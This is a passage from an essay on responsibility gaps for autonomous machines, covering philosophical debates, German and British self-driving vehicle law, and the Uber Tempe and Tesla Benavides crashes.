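### Taking a known risk

Matthias's second premise is doubtful because we often blame people for releasing something whose particular acts they could not predict. Nyholm (2017) gives the example of dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. Someone who knowingly uses such equipment can be responsible for the harm it does because he knew that he could not predict or control it.

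Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote he says that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. It does not seem so different. If a company knew that its lifts occasionally stranded people for half an hour and sold one to a hospital without saying so, we would blame it for what happened to a patient who got stuck, not just for failing to warn the hospital.

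Matthias's own examples also suggest that learning is not the reason nobody is to blame. In one, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. In the other, a vehicle steers itself and learns from video images which kinds of ground are hard to cross. It also falls into a hole, and he again thinks nobody is responsible. Only the second vehicle learns, but people are excused in both cases because they took a reasonable risk and were unlucky. If the technician had ignored a storm warning, or the programmer had never tried the software on rough ground, we would blame them.

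In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander has the kind of control that responsibility requires. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she could give such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. A commander who orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in similar situations it might have bombed another column or nothing at all. But she does control whether anyone in the region is at risk from the drone.

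Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

Himmelreich describes the commander as controlling the outcome that "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed". This is bound to be true once she has launched the drone, so controlling it is no more than controlling the launch. It would be better to say that she controls whether to impose a risk of a certain size. Launching a drone that attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in ten is much worse than launching one that does so on one mission in a million. To be responsible, she must also have known the size of the risk or been at fault for not knowing it. Himmelreich recognises that knowledge is a separate condition, which a commander might fail to meet.

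Himmelreich also uses "responsible" in a broader sense than Sparrow. In one of his cases, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save a climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team should have to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one. Sparrow could reply that he was looking for someone to charge with a war crime, not someone who merely owes an explanation. On Himmelreich's argument there is someone to question, but whether that person is also to blame depends on how carefully they weighed the risk.

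### Learning without unpredictability

The third premise connects learning with unpredictability, but either can occur without the other. Consider a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. This takes ten steps from 26, but 111 steps from 27, reaching 9,232 on the way. The rule is short and never changes, but the only obvious way to find out what it will do with 27 is to run it. A programmer could do that in advance, but not with a fixed program that responds to tomorrow's traffic, because its inputs are not yet available.

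A machine can also learn and still be predictable in the ways that matter, like the gun that learns only to correct for wear in its barrel. And learning can end before anyone uses the machine, as with the recognition software that Roff's definition excludes.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program for detecting lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose engineers freeze the weights of a program like this and test it on 10,000 people known to be healthy. It wrongly reports cancer in 200 of them, a false-alarm rate of 2%. A clinic that uses it on another 5,000 healthy people of the same kind should expect about 100 false alarms, and very probably between 75 and 125.

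Nobody can predict who those hundred people will be, and perhaps nobody will ever be able to explain why the program misread a particular specimen. But the clinic knows enough to decide whether to use the program, to warn its patients and to arrange second tests. If the clinic tells patients that a positive result is certain, it is to blame for their unnecessary operations.

Matthias anticipated this kind of reply. In a footnote he says that a statistical fact, such as that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance, is no guarantee against errors and therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". We cannot tell from a failure rate whom to blame for a particular failure. But nobody can guarantee that a brake or a medicine will never fail either, and we still judge their makers by whether the risk was acceptable and whether they made enough effort to measure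 it.

A better defence of Matthias is that failure rates are reliable only while conditions resemble those of the test, and that learned systems can fail in ways testers do not expect. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a car's vision system. The system might give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it might give a 26% probability of a pedestrian and 67% of a road sign. Testers who assumed that similar images would produce similar results could easily miss this.

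The engineers' ignorance may then be a good excuse, but the excuse weakens with time. An engineer who had never heard of such failures might reasonably not have tested for them, but failing to test for them once they are well known is careless. The excuse depends on what people in her position could have found out, so it applies equally to an unexpected fault in a program that someone wrote by hand.

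If a machine never stops learning, any test of it will eventually go out of date, as with the inspector's January reading of the lift. Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise a learning machine, because it is too fast or has better information than they do. He is right that nobody could approve every decision of a program that controls sixteen lifts. But the building's manager can check the waiting times each week and restore the old settings if waits have become longer. If she never checks, she is to blame for that failure, even though she could not have predicted which executive would miss his meeting.

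### Does the machine make the decision?

These objections do not defeat Sparrow's argument, since he agrees that unpredictability is not enough. Michael Robillard attacks the stronger kind of autonomy that Sparrow needs. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he contends that it is incoherent to say that a weapon genuinely makes decisions but is not morally responsible for them. He thinks such weapons only carry out decisions that people have made. A newspaper essay, *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us*, similarly describes the programmers of autonomous weapons as people "whose intentions are written into the system software".

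Robillard's objection works well against Sparrow's aircraft. If the aircraft really wanted revenge and knew that the soldiers had surrendered, it would be hard to explain why it was not a murderer. But the objection does not hold as a general rule, since a dog can decide whom to bite without being morally responsible for the bite. The point about programmers' intentions applies as poorly to learned weights as the ICRC's similar argument did, since nobody intended the robot dog to gallop. Still, someone meant it to experiment with its own walk and could have limited its speed. More accurately, people decide how much to leave to the machine and have to answer for that decision.

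Nyholm accepts that machines can be agents of a kind, but denies that they usually act independently. A self-driving car pursues a goal and follows rules, and people can stop it or update its software. It cannot discuss its reasons or defend what it did. Nyholm compares it to a small child raking leaves because a parent told him to. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the task and is watching, so the two are gardening together.

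In another of his examples, an adult and a child rob a bank. The adult has the idea and supervises while the child holds the gun. The adult is responsible, although the child does most of the work. This is awkward for Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, because most of us readily blame the officers who arm children and send them to fight. Sparrow could reply that we blame the officers for using children at all, not for each killing. But an officer who sent armed children into a village could hardly escape blame for the deaths there by saying that the children decided whom to shoot.

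Sparrow claims that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false even when the agent is an adult human. If a guard is ordered to shoot trespassers and does so, the guard acts autonomously, but whoever gave the order is also responsible for the shooting.

Sparrow has a better answer to the idea that people supervise these machines. He predicted that air combat would become too fast for anyone to approve each attack, and that pilots would have to rely on a computer's judgment about which aircraft were hostile. Nyholm can deal with some of these cases by tracing responsibility back to the people who designed the computer or decided to use it. He concedes that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of robots altogether.

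For more ordinary cases, Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. The answers would help identify who is responsible, whether the machine followed written rules or learned ones.

### Harm without carelessness

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in the gap to say when it occurs. He imagines an engineer who sends out a new autonomous vehicle that she cannot control or predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. It injures some bystanders. She is to blame because she was negligent, so a gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Königs asks what conduct would be blameless when an autonomous machine causes harm but blameworthy when a conventional machine causes the same harm.

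The robot dog is not an example. If its maker never tested it near children, the maker was careless. If the maker tested it for thousands of hours in family homes, limited its speed and warned parents about the remaining risk, a freak collision may be nobody's fault. But the same would be true of a clockwork dog with an equally good record.

Defenders of the gap have a stronger case if they compare the machine with a person. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine that can act, but is not a moral agent, does something for which nobody is responsible, although a person who did the same thing would be. Suppose some pilots attack surrendering soldiers because they do not bother to look properly, and an air force replaces them with drones that make fewer such mistakes. The pilots were guilty, but perhaps nobody is when a well-tested drone makes the same mistake.

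Königs objects that this definition depends on which person we imagine, because a careful pilot might also make an innocent mistake. That is true, but some human mistakes are not innocent, and machines can replace some of those with blameless accidents. This seems to be a real gap, but it has nothing to do with learning. A railway that replaces its crossing keepers with automatic barriers will no longer have drunk keepers to blame for accidents, even though the barriers follow fixed rules.

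Sparrow and Königs disagree about whether such a gap is bad. Sparrow thinks that if nobody is responsible for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin. Königs replies that armies can show respect in other ways, above all by not killing civilians, and that doing so might even require autonomous weapons. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that responsibility must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, but warns that a commander who refuses to use AI when it could reduce civilian harm may have dirty hands.

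John Danaher had earlier worried that people would want to punish someone for harm caused by robots and find no suitable culprit. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that we should sometimes welcome such gaps in responsibility, because machines can relieve people of some of the burden of tragic choices.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, a 2025 reply to Königs, Marc Champagne argues that Königs cannot accept responsibility gaps and remain unworried, because a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. But Königs had already said that if the word "gap" implied a problem, he would deny that there are any gaps. Champagne may be right about the word, but this does not show that anything is wrong when a careful company's machine causes an accident.

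Other philosophers reject the idea of a gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. This is plausible if responsibility includes having to explain what happened and put it right, but no change in our practices could make a careful engineer deserve blame. Kiener (2025) thinks that many people are usually responsible, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many. That fits a disaster to which several careless companies contributed, but it fits the freak collision less well, because many people can be involved without any of them having done wrong.

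Hindriks and Veluwenkamp take a more useful approach in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that what matters is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. For example, a 2% false-alarm rate might be acceptable in a region with no pathologist but not in a city hospital with several. Veluwenkamp went further in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), which calls the present concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

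Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that some of the disagreement repeats an old dispute, not specific to machines, about the place of resentment and similar attitudes in responsibility. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment will find more responsibility gaps than someone who thinks it is mainly about owing an explanation.

### Who pays if nobody is to blame?

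Someone may have to pay for an accident without deserving blame. Matthias treats payment and blame together, but his Mars example shows why he should have separated them. He says that society bears the cost of the lost vehicle although nobody is responsible for losing it, and he mentions taxation and insurance as ways of sharing such costs. Königs does separate blame from the duty to compensate, and suggests that requiring blameless people to pay for damage they have caused need not be unjust.

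Compensation does not follow automatically, however. Burton and colleagues distinguish the responsibility gap from a "liability gap", in which victims bear the loss. In English law, a hospital is normally vicariously liable for its doctors' negligence. If a machine chooses the treatment, there may be no negligent doctor, and the patient could be worse off because the hospital bought a machine. Burton and colleagues want the law to be neutral between technologies, so that it does not distort decisions about adopting them.

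Like the gap in blame, this gap in compensation does not depend on whether the machine learns. A machine that calculated doses from a fixed table could also leave the patient uncompensated. Legislators can close the gap by making someone strictly liable or requiring insurance, and some have barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

They cannot close a gap in blame in the same way, because a statute that makes a careful person pay does not make her culpable. Sparrow rightly warns that people who want a culprit may blame the officer who launched the weapon, even if she took every reasonable precaution.

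## German and British driving laws that write the line into statute

Legislators who wanted driverless cars on public roads had to decide in advance who would pay for a crash, who could be prosecuted and who had to watch the traffic, even though philosophers still disagreed about responsibility gaps. Germany and Britain have both done this by drawing a line in statute, but they draw it in different places.

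Three levels of SAE International's scale of driving automation help to locate the two lines. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while a driver constantly watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system signals that it is reaching its limits, usually with a few seconds' warning. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop even if nobody takes over. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists Level 4 as "high driving automation" and Level 5 as "full driving automation", in keeping with SAE's advice against the word "autonomous".

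### The driver of an automated car

Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) dates from 1909 and has had rules for "highly or fully automated" driving since 2017 and for "autonomous" driving since 2021. The research service explains that "highly or fully automated" covers only Level 3. The statute therefore gives "automated" a special meaning, unrelated to following rules set in advance. The software in either kind of car may be hand-written, learned from data or a mixture of both.

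The old phrase was confusing because "full" automation is Level 5 on the SAE scale, while an EU regulation uses "fully automated" for Level 4. In 2026 the German parliament shortened the phrase to "automated", partly to distinguish automated driving more clearly from autonomous driving. The upper house, the Bundesrat, consented on 8 May (*Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026).

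Whoever switches on the automated function is still legally the driver, even with both hands off the wheel. The driver may turn away from the traffic and read emails, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system signals. The driver must also take over without delay on noticing that the conditions for using the function no longer hold, or when obvious circumstances should make this clear. Someone whose system is meant only for motorways, for example, must stop reading once the car turns onto a country road, even if no signal sounds.

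The manufacturer must declare that the driver can override the system at any time, and that the system can detect when the driver must take control and gives enough warning before handing over.

### Supervising an autonomous car from elsewhere

Under the 2021 rules, an autonomous car is one that can do all the driving itself within an area the authorities have approved. It needs no driver, so the people inside are passengers. They can switch the autonomous function off, but they have no duty to watch the road or take over.

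The Act instead requires a "technical supervisor", a human being who may be miles away. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid white line. The car has to stop in as safe a place as possible, turn on its hazard lights, propose a way round and send the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre is safe. If a supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, the car has to reject it and stop. It must also stop if it loses the radio link.

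The supervisor must also switch off the autonomous function as soon as the system indicates that this is necessary, assess the system's reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers immediately if the car has brought itself to a safe stop. The system triggers each of these duties, and the Act expressly does not require anyone to monitor the journey constantly. In this respect the supervisor has less to do than the driver of an automated car, who must also notice obvious problems that the system has missed.

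German law requires a company testing a prototype with an automated or autonomous function on public roads to have someone monitor the vehicle at all times. If the function is autonomous, that person must be on site. A prototype autonomous car therefore needs more monitoring than an approved automated one. How much human attention the law requires depends heavily on whether the authorities are satisfied that the machine works.

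### What stays the same for a German pedestrian

Someone injured by either kind of car can claim against its keeper, roughly the person or company that runs the car and pays its costs. The keeper is strictly liable for deaths, injuries and property damage that the car causes in operation, unless force majeure caused the accident. According to the Bundestag's research service, a software fault does not normally count as force majeure, because it is part of the ordinary risk of running a car. The injured person can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer. She does not have to find out whether the software or a person was at fault.

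The driver of an automated car is liable too, unless he proves that he was not at fault. The car must record when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over, which helps to settle whether he was at fault. With an autonomous car, the injured person has to prove that the technical supervisor was careless. This difference rarely affects whether the injured person is compensated, because the keeper's insurer has to pay in any case.

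The Act limits how much a keeper must pay under strict liability. For an ordinary car, the cap is €5 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage. Legislators doubled both caps, to €10 million and €2 million, for automated driving and set the same caps for autonomous driving. If an automated or autonomous car hit a bus queue and caused injuries worth €8 million, the victims could recover the full amount from the keeper under strict liability. If a person had been driving an ordinary car, the victims would have to prove fault to recover the last €3 million.

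### Who is driving in Britain?

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses "automated" for the vehicle and "autonomously" for the way it travels. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The definition does not refer to learning, and a car can meet it with somebody in the driving seat.

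In 2025 Germany began to permit remote driving, in which a person steers a car from a control room. A car steered this way would not be travelling autonomously under the British definition, even with nobody inside.

German law draws the line for "autonomous" driving between Levels 3 and 4, while British law draws it roughly between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car fails the British test because its driver has to monitor the road. A Level 3 car seems to pass, as long as being ready to respond to a signal does not count as monitoring. The same Level 3 car could therefore be "automated" but not "autonomous" in Germany, yet travel "autonomously" in Britain.

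The transport secretary must authorise a car before anyone can use it in this way. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the car must be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally, and that the aim is for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* counts a car as travelling legally if it has only "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

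Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard for as long as it is authorised, including after software updates. Regulators can fine this company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information they need, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

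The person in a position to take the controls is the "user-in-charge". Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence through the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light while she is watching a film, nobody can prosecute her for that. She still has other responsibilities, such as making sure the car is insured, and she must be fit to drive because she may have to take over.

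The system can require her to take over by issuing what the Act calls a "transition demand". The demand must be noticeable and give her enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. Her immunity ends when that time runs out, whether or not she has taken the wheel. The car must also be able to respond safely if she does nothing, for example by stopping.

Some cars will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during their journeys, rather like Germany's technical supervisor. Britain therefore also distinguishes, within its "autonomous" category, between cars with a user-in-charge and cars without one, a line very similar to the German one.

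The main rules on compensation are in an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting injuries, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The 2024 Act ties this duty to its own authorisation system.

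### Two laws with few cars

Much of the British scheme has yet to take effect. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's review, noted that the central definitions were not yet in force. In June 2025 the government announced plans to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Ministers also need to write a statement of safety principles, which under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The insurer's duty has been in force since 2021, but ministers had not recognised any vehicle as capable of driving itself when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

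Germany's rules are in force but have had little to govern. On 27 April 2026 the federal motor authority told the Bundestag's research service that no vehicle in the country had an operating permit for Level 4. It had approved two Level 3 systems, one from Mercedes-Benz and one from BMW, which cost buyers about €6,000 extra. Early in 2026 both companies announced they would drop the systems because they were expensive and few customers wanted them. Nobody knows how many cars with these systems are on German roads. Judges have therefore had few opportunities to apply either country's rules, and the law on difficult cases may change when they do.

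### A traffic offence without a driver

ACE (2023), a German motoring club, accepted that autonomous driving did not change the keeper's strict liability. It was more worried about punishment, because only a natural person can commit a traffic offence under German law, and it asked who would be held responsible for offences by an autonomous vehicle.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 allows an officer to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice is not itself a fine, but the manufacturer must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

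Holding the manufacturer responsible can help get faults fixed as well as assign blame. As with patrol robots, a software fault may affect the whole fleet, and the manufacturer, unlike a passenger in the back seat, can correct it. British regulators could use their powers over self-driving entities for the same purpose.

### One collision under both countries' rules

A motorist has broken down at the edge of a motorway and is standing behind her car. Another car approaches in slow traffic with its driving system switched on, while its only occupant answers emails. The system misclassifies her as part of a road sign and gives no warning, and the car hits her and breaks her leg. Her losses come to £90,000, or roughly €100,000.

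If this happens in Germany and the other car is automated, the keeper's insurer pays. The man answering emails was the driver, so the law presumes he was at fault. He can probably rebut the presumption, because the Act allowed him to look away, the system gave no signal and nothing obvious was wrong. A prosecution for negligently injuring her would probably fail for the same reasons.

If the car is autonomous, the keeper's insurer pays the same sum. The keeper is more likely to be a company, since the German government assumed in its bill for the 2021 rules, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, that private citizens would not keep such cars in the foreseeable future. The man answering emails was a passenger and did nothing wrong. The technical supervisor received no signal, so he is not to blame either.

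In Britain, if the car had only Level 2 driver assistance, the man was an ordinary driver who should have been watching the road. His insurer pays because he was negligent, and prosecutors can charge him with careless driving. If the car was travelling autonomously under the 2024 Act, its insurer pays under the 2018 Act, and he is immune from prosecution for the way it drove.

| Category of car | Who pays the injured motorist | Who may face prosecution | Who had to watch |
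|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: automated | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The driver, if he missed a signal or an obvious problem | Nobody constantly, but the driver had to be ready to take over |
| Germany: autonomous | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The technical supervisor, if he carelessly ignored a signal | Nobody constantly, but the supervisor had to respond to signals |
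| Britain: driver assistance | The driver's insurer, if the driver was careless | The driver | The driver, constantly |
| Britain: autonomous, with a user-in-charge | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | Nobody for the driving itself; the self-driving entity, if it misled regulators about safety | Nobody constantly, but the user-in-charge had to respond to a transition demand |
| Britain: autonomous, with no user-in-charge | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | As above, with similar offences for the licensed operator | The operator had to detect problems and respond |

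The category matters a great deal to the man answering emails, and in Britain it can decide whether he has committed a crime. It hardly affects the woman with the broken leg, because a motor insurer pays her about the same amount in every case.

### Where the category does affect compensation

The injured woman's compensation is less secure in Britain than in Germany. If the man in the Level 2 car had been watching carefully, but the car swerved too suddenly for anyone to correct it, he would not have been negligent, and she could not have recovered from him or his insurer. She would have had to sue the manufacturer and prove that the car was defective, which could be slow and expensive. If the car had been travelling autonomously, its insurer would have had to pay.

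This difference comes from the law on ordinary cars. British law has never made drivers or keepers strictly liable for accidents, so Parliament had to create a new claim for victims of accidents in which no driver could have been negligent. Germany already had strict liability and could leave it almost unchanged. If Britain made insurers pay without proof of fault for all cars, the difference would disappear without any change to the definition of "autonomously".

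In Germany, a keeper is not strictly liable for a vehicle that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour on level ground, unless it is an autonomous vehicle in autonomous mode. For example, two identical shuttle buses might have a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour. One has a driver who may look away but must be ready to take over, and the other runs in autonomous mode with a technical supervisor. If each knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist hit by the driverless shuttle can rely on strict liability, but the other has to prove that someone was at fault.

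The comparison test gives an awkward result here, because the shuttles are equally dangerous and the cyclists have the same injuries. The driver may have been lawfully reading a newspaper, which weakens the argument that a driver on board makes a slow vehicle safer or at least gives the cyclist someone to sue. It seems more likely that the exemption suited tractors and other slow machines with attentive drivers, and that legislators withdrew it for autonomous vehicles without considering slow automated ones.

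These laws also affect whether the person in the driving seat can get compensation. German keepers are not strictly liable to someone who was helping to operate the vehicle, which presumably includes the driver of an automated car even while he is reading emails. This exclusion does not apply to a passenger in an autonomous car. In Britain, a driver who crashes through his own carelessness has no one to claim against, but the 2018 Act lets an insured user-in-charge claim from the insurer if the car injures her while driving itself, unless the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting it start driving itself when this was inappropriate. These rules follow from who was driving, and they do not affect a pedestrian's claim.

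### Does the line describe the machine at all?

A critic could object that the statutes only assign tasks to people, and that "autonomous" is the name of one such assignment, not of a difference between machines.

German history supports the critic. *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, a 2012 report from the Bundesanstalt für Straßenwesen, concluded that a driver who relied entirely on an automated system would breach a driver's duties. An earlier paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describes Level 3 driving as unlawful, or at least doubtful, until the law changed. The relevant German rules took effect on 21 June 2017, so someone who drove the same Level 3 car on 20 and 21 June was clearly allowed to look away from the road only on the second day.

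The British definition depends even more openly on what people do. If a company puts a trained safety driver in a car to watch the road and take the wheel when needed, the car does not travel autonomously. If she gets out and nobody else is monitoring it, the same car with the same software does travel autonomously. Taken literally, the definition means that even a nervous user-in-charge who watches the road stops her car from travelling autonomously. Fortunately, she keeps her immunity from prosecution, because that depends on whether the feature is on and she is not controlling the car.

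The critic is right about the definitions but overlooks the conditions attached to them. A German driver may look away only if the car can detect when the driver must take over and give a warning in time. A driverless car must be able to detect its own limits and stop safely. These are testable properties of the machine, and legislators assigned the tasks as they did because they thought suitable machines would have them.

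The properties these laws require differ from those that philosophers and weapons experts usually associate with autonomy. A car does not need to learn or choose its passengers' destination to qualify. Unpredictability counts against it, since officials are unlikely to approve a car if they cannot predict whether it will stop at a crossing. A shuttle with a short, fixed program might qualify as autonomous in Germany because it drives slowly and stops whenever anything is in its way. A much more sophisticated car that learns from every journey might not qualify, because it occasionally fails to detect that it needs help.

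A defender of these laws can therefore accept that the line mainly assigns tasks. People need to know whether they have to watch the road, and a statute that settles this in advance is useful. But the justification for letting a user-in-charge stop watching has to be evidence that the car is safe enough when nobody watches. The label cannot provide that justification. Saying that the user need not watch because the car is travelling autonomously is nearly a tautology, since the British definition already requires that nobody is monitoring the car.

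Legislators can also impose a duty on people without knowing how well they perform it. A German driver who has been reading for forty minutes must still notice an obvious problem and take over without delay. In the Tesla and Uber crashes, drivers were not watching cars that needed supervision, which is a reason to test the driver as carefully as the car.

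## Crashes in which a person was supposed to be watching

Elaine Herzberg died in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's test cars hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Naibel Benavides Leon died in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, after a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction. Both cars needed constant supervision, unlike certain approved cars that German and British law let people stop watching. The person supervising the Uber car was looking at a phone, and the Tesla's driver was reaching for one.

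### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo with a driving system that could follow a mapped 11-mile route by itself. The system was still in development, so Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash using the car's data and cameras, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of the last few seconds.

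Herzberg was crossing at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and classified her as a vehicle. The car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then classified her as an unknown object and switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown", before changing to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds before impact, "unknown" at 1.5 seconds and "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored its record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking towards the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

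With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

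The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought their radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the system may have done somewhat worse on the road.

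While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. Her last glance down began about six seconds before the crash and lasted five. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although her lawyers later said she was looking at work messages on a different phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

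Some of the car's worst failings were rules that people at Uber had set in advance, although news reports described the car as fully autonomous. The rules told the software to ignore an object's history when its classification changed, to wait one second before emergency braking, and not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. A person could see that these rules were dangerous without predicting what a learning machine would do.

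### The case against the operator

Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutors had worked with Uber. In a March 2019 letter, she concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, would or should have seen. In August 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

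At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road (Newsday, 2023). Her lawyer replied that a crash had been inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019).

A good deal of evidence supported the lawyer's criticism of Uber. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though its few checks in the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It also had no safety department. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. The agency has no power to determine legal fault.

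Vasquez and Uber were both to blame for the death. Vasquez could have put her phone away, and Uber knew that operators sometimes used their phones, yet had removed other protections against that danger. The criminal courts punished only Vasquez, the person nearest to the death.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The Autopilot in George McGee's 2019 Tesla Model S combined automatic steering with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. It was a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road at all times. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash and what the two sides disputed.

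McGee was driving on a dark rural road where Autopilot would have kept the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the automatic steering stayed on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. He later told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. It ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

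In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattentive driving, including one earlier on the day of the crash. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's family, but their claims against Tesla over Autopilot's design and the company's warnings went to trial. On 1 August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

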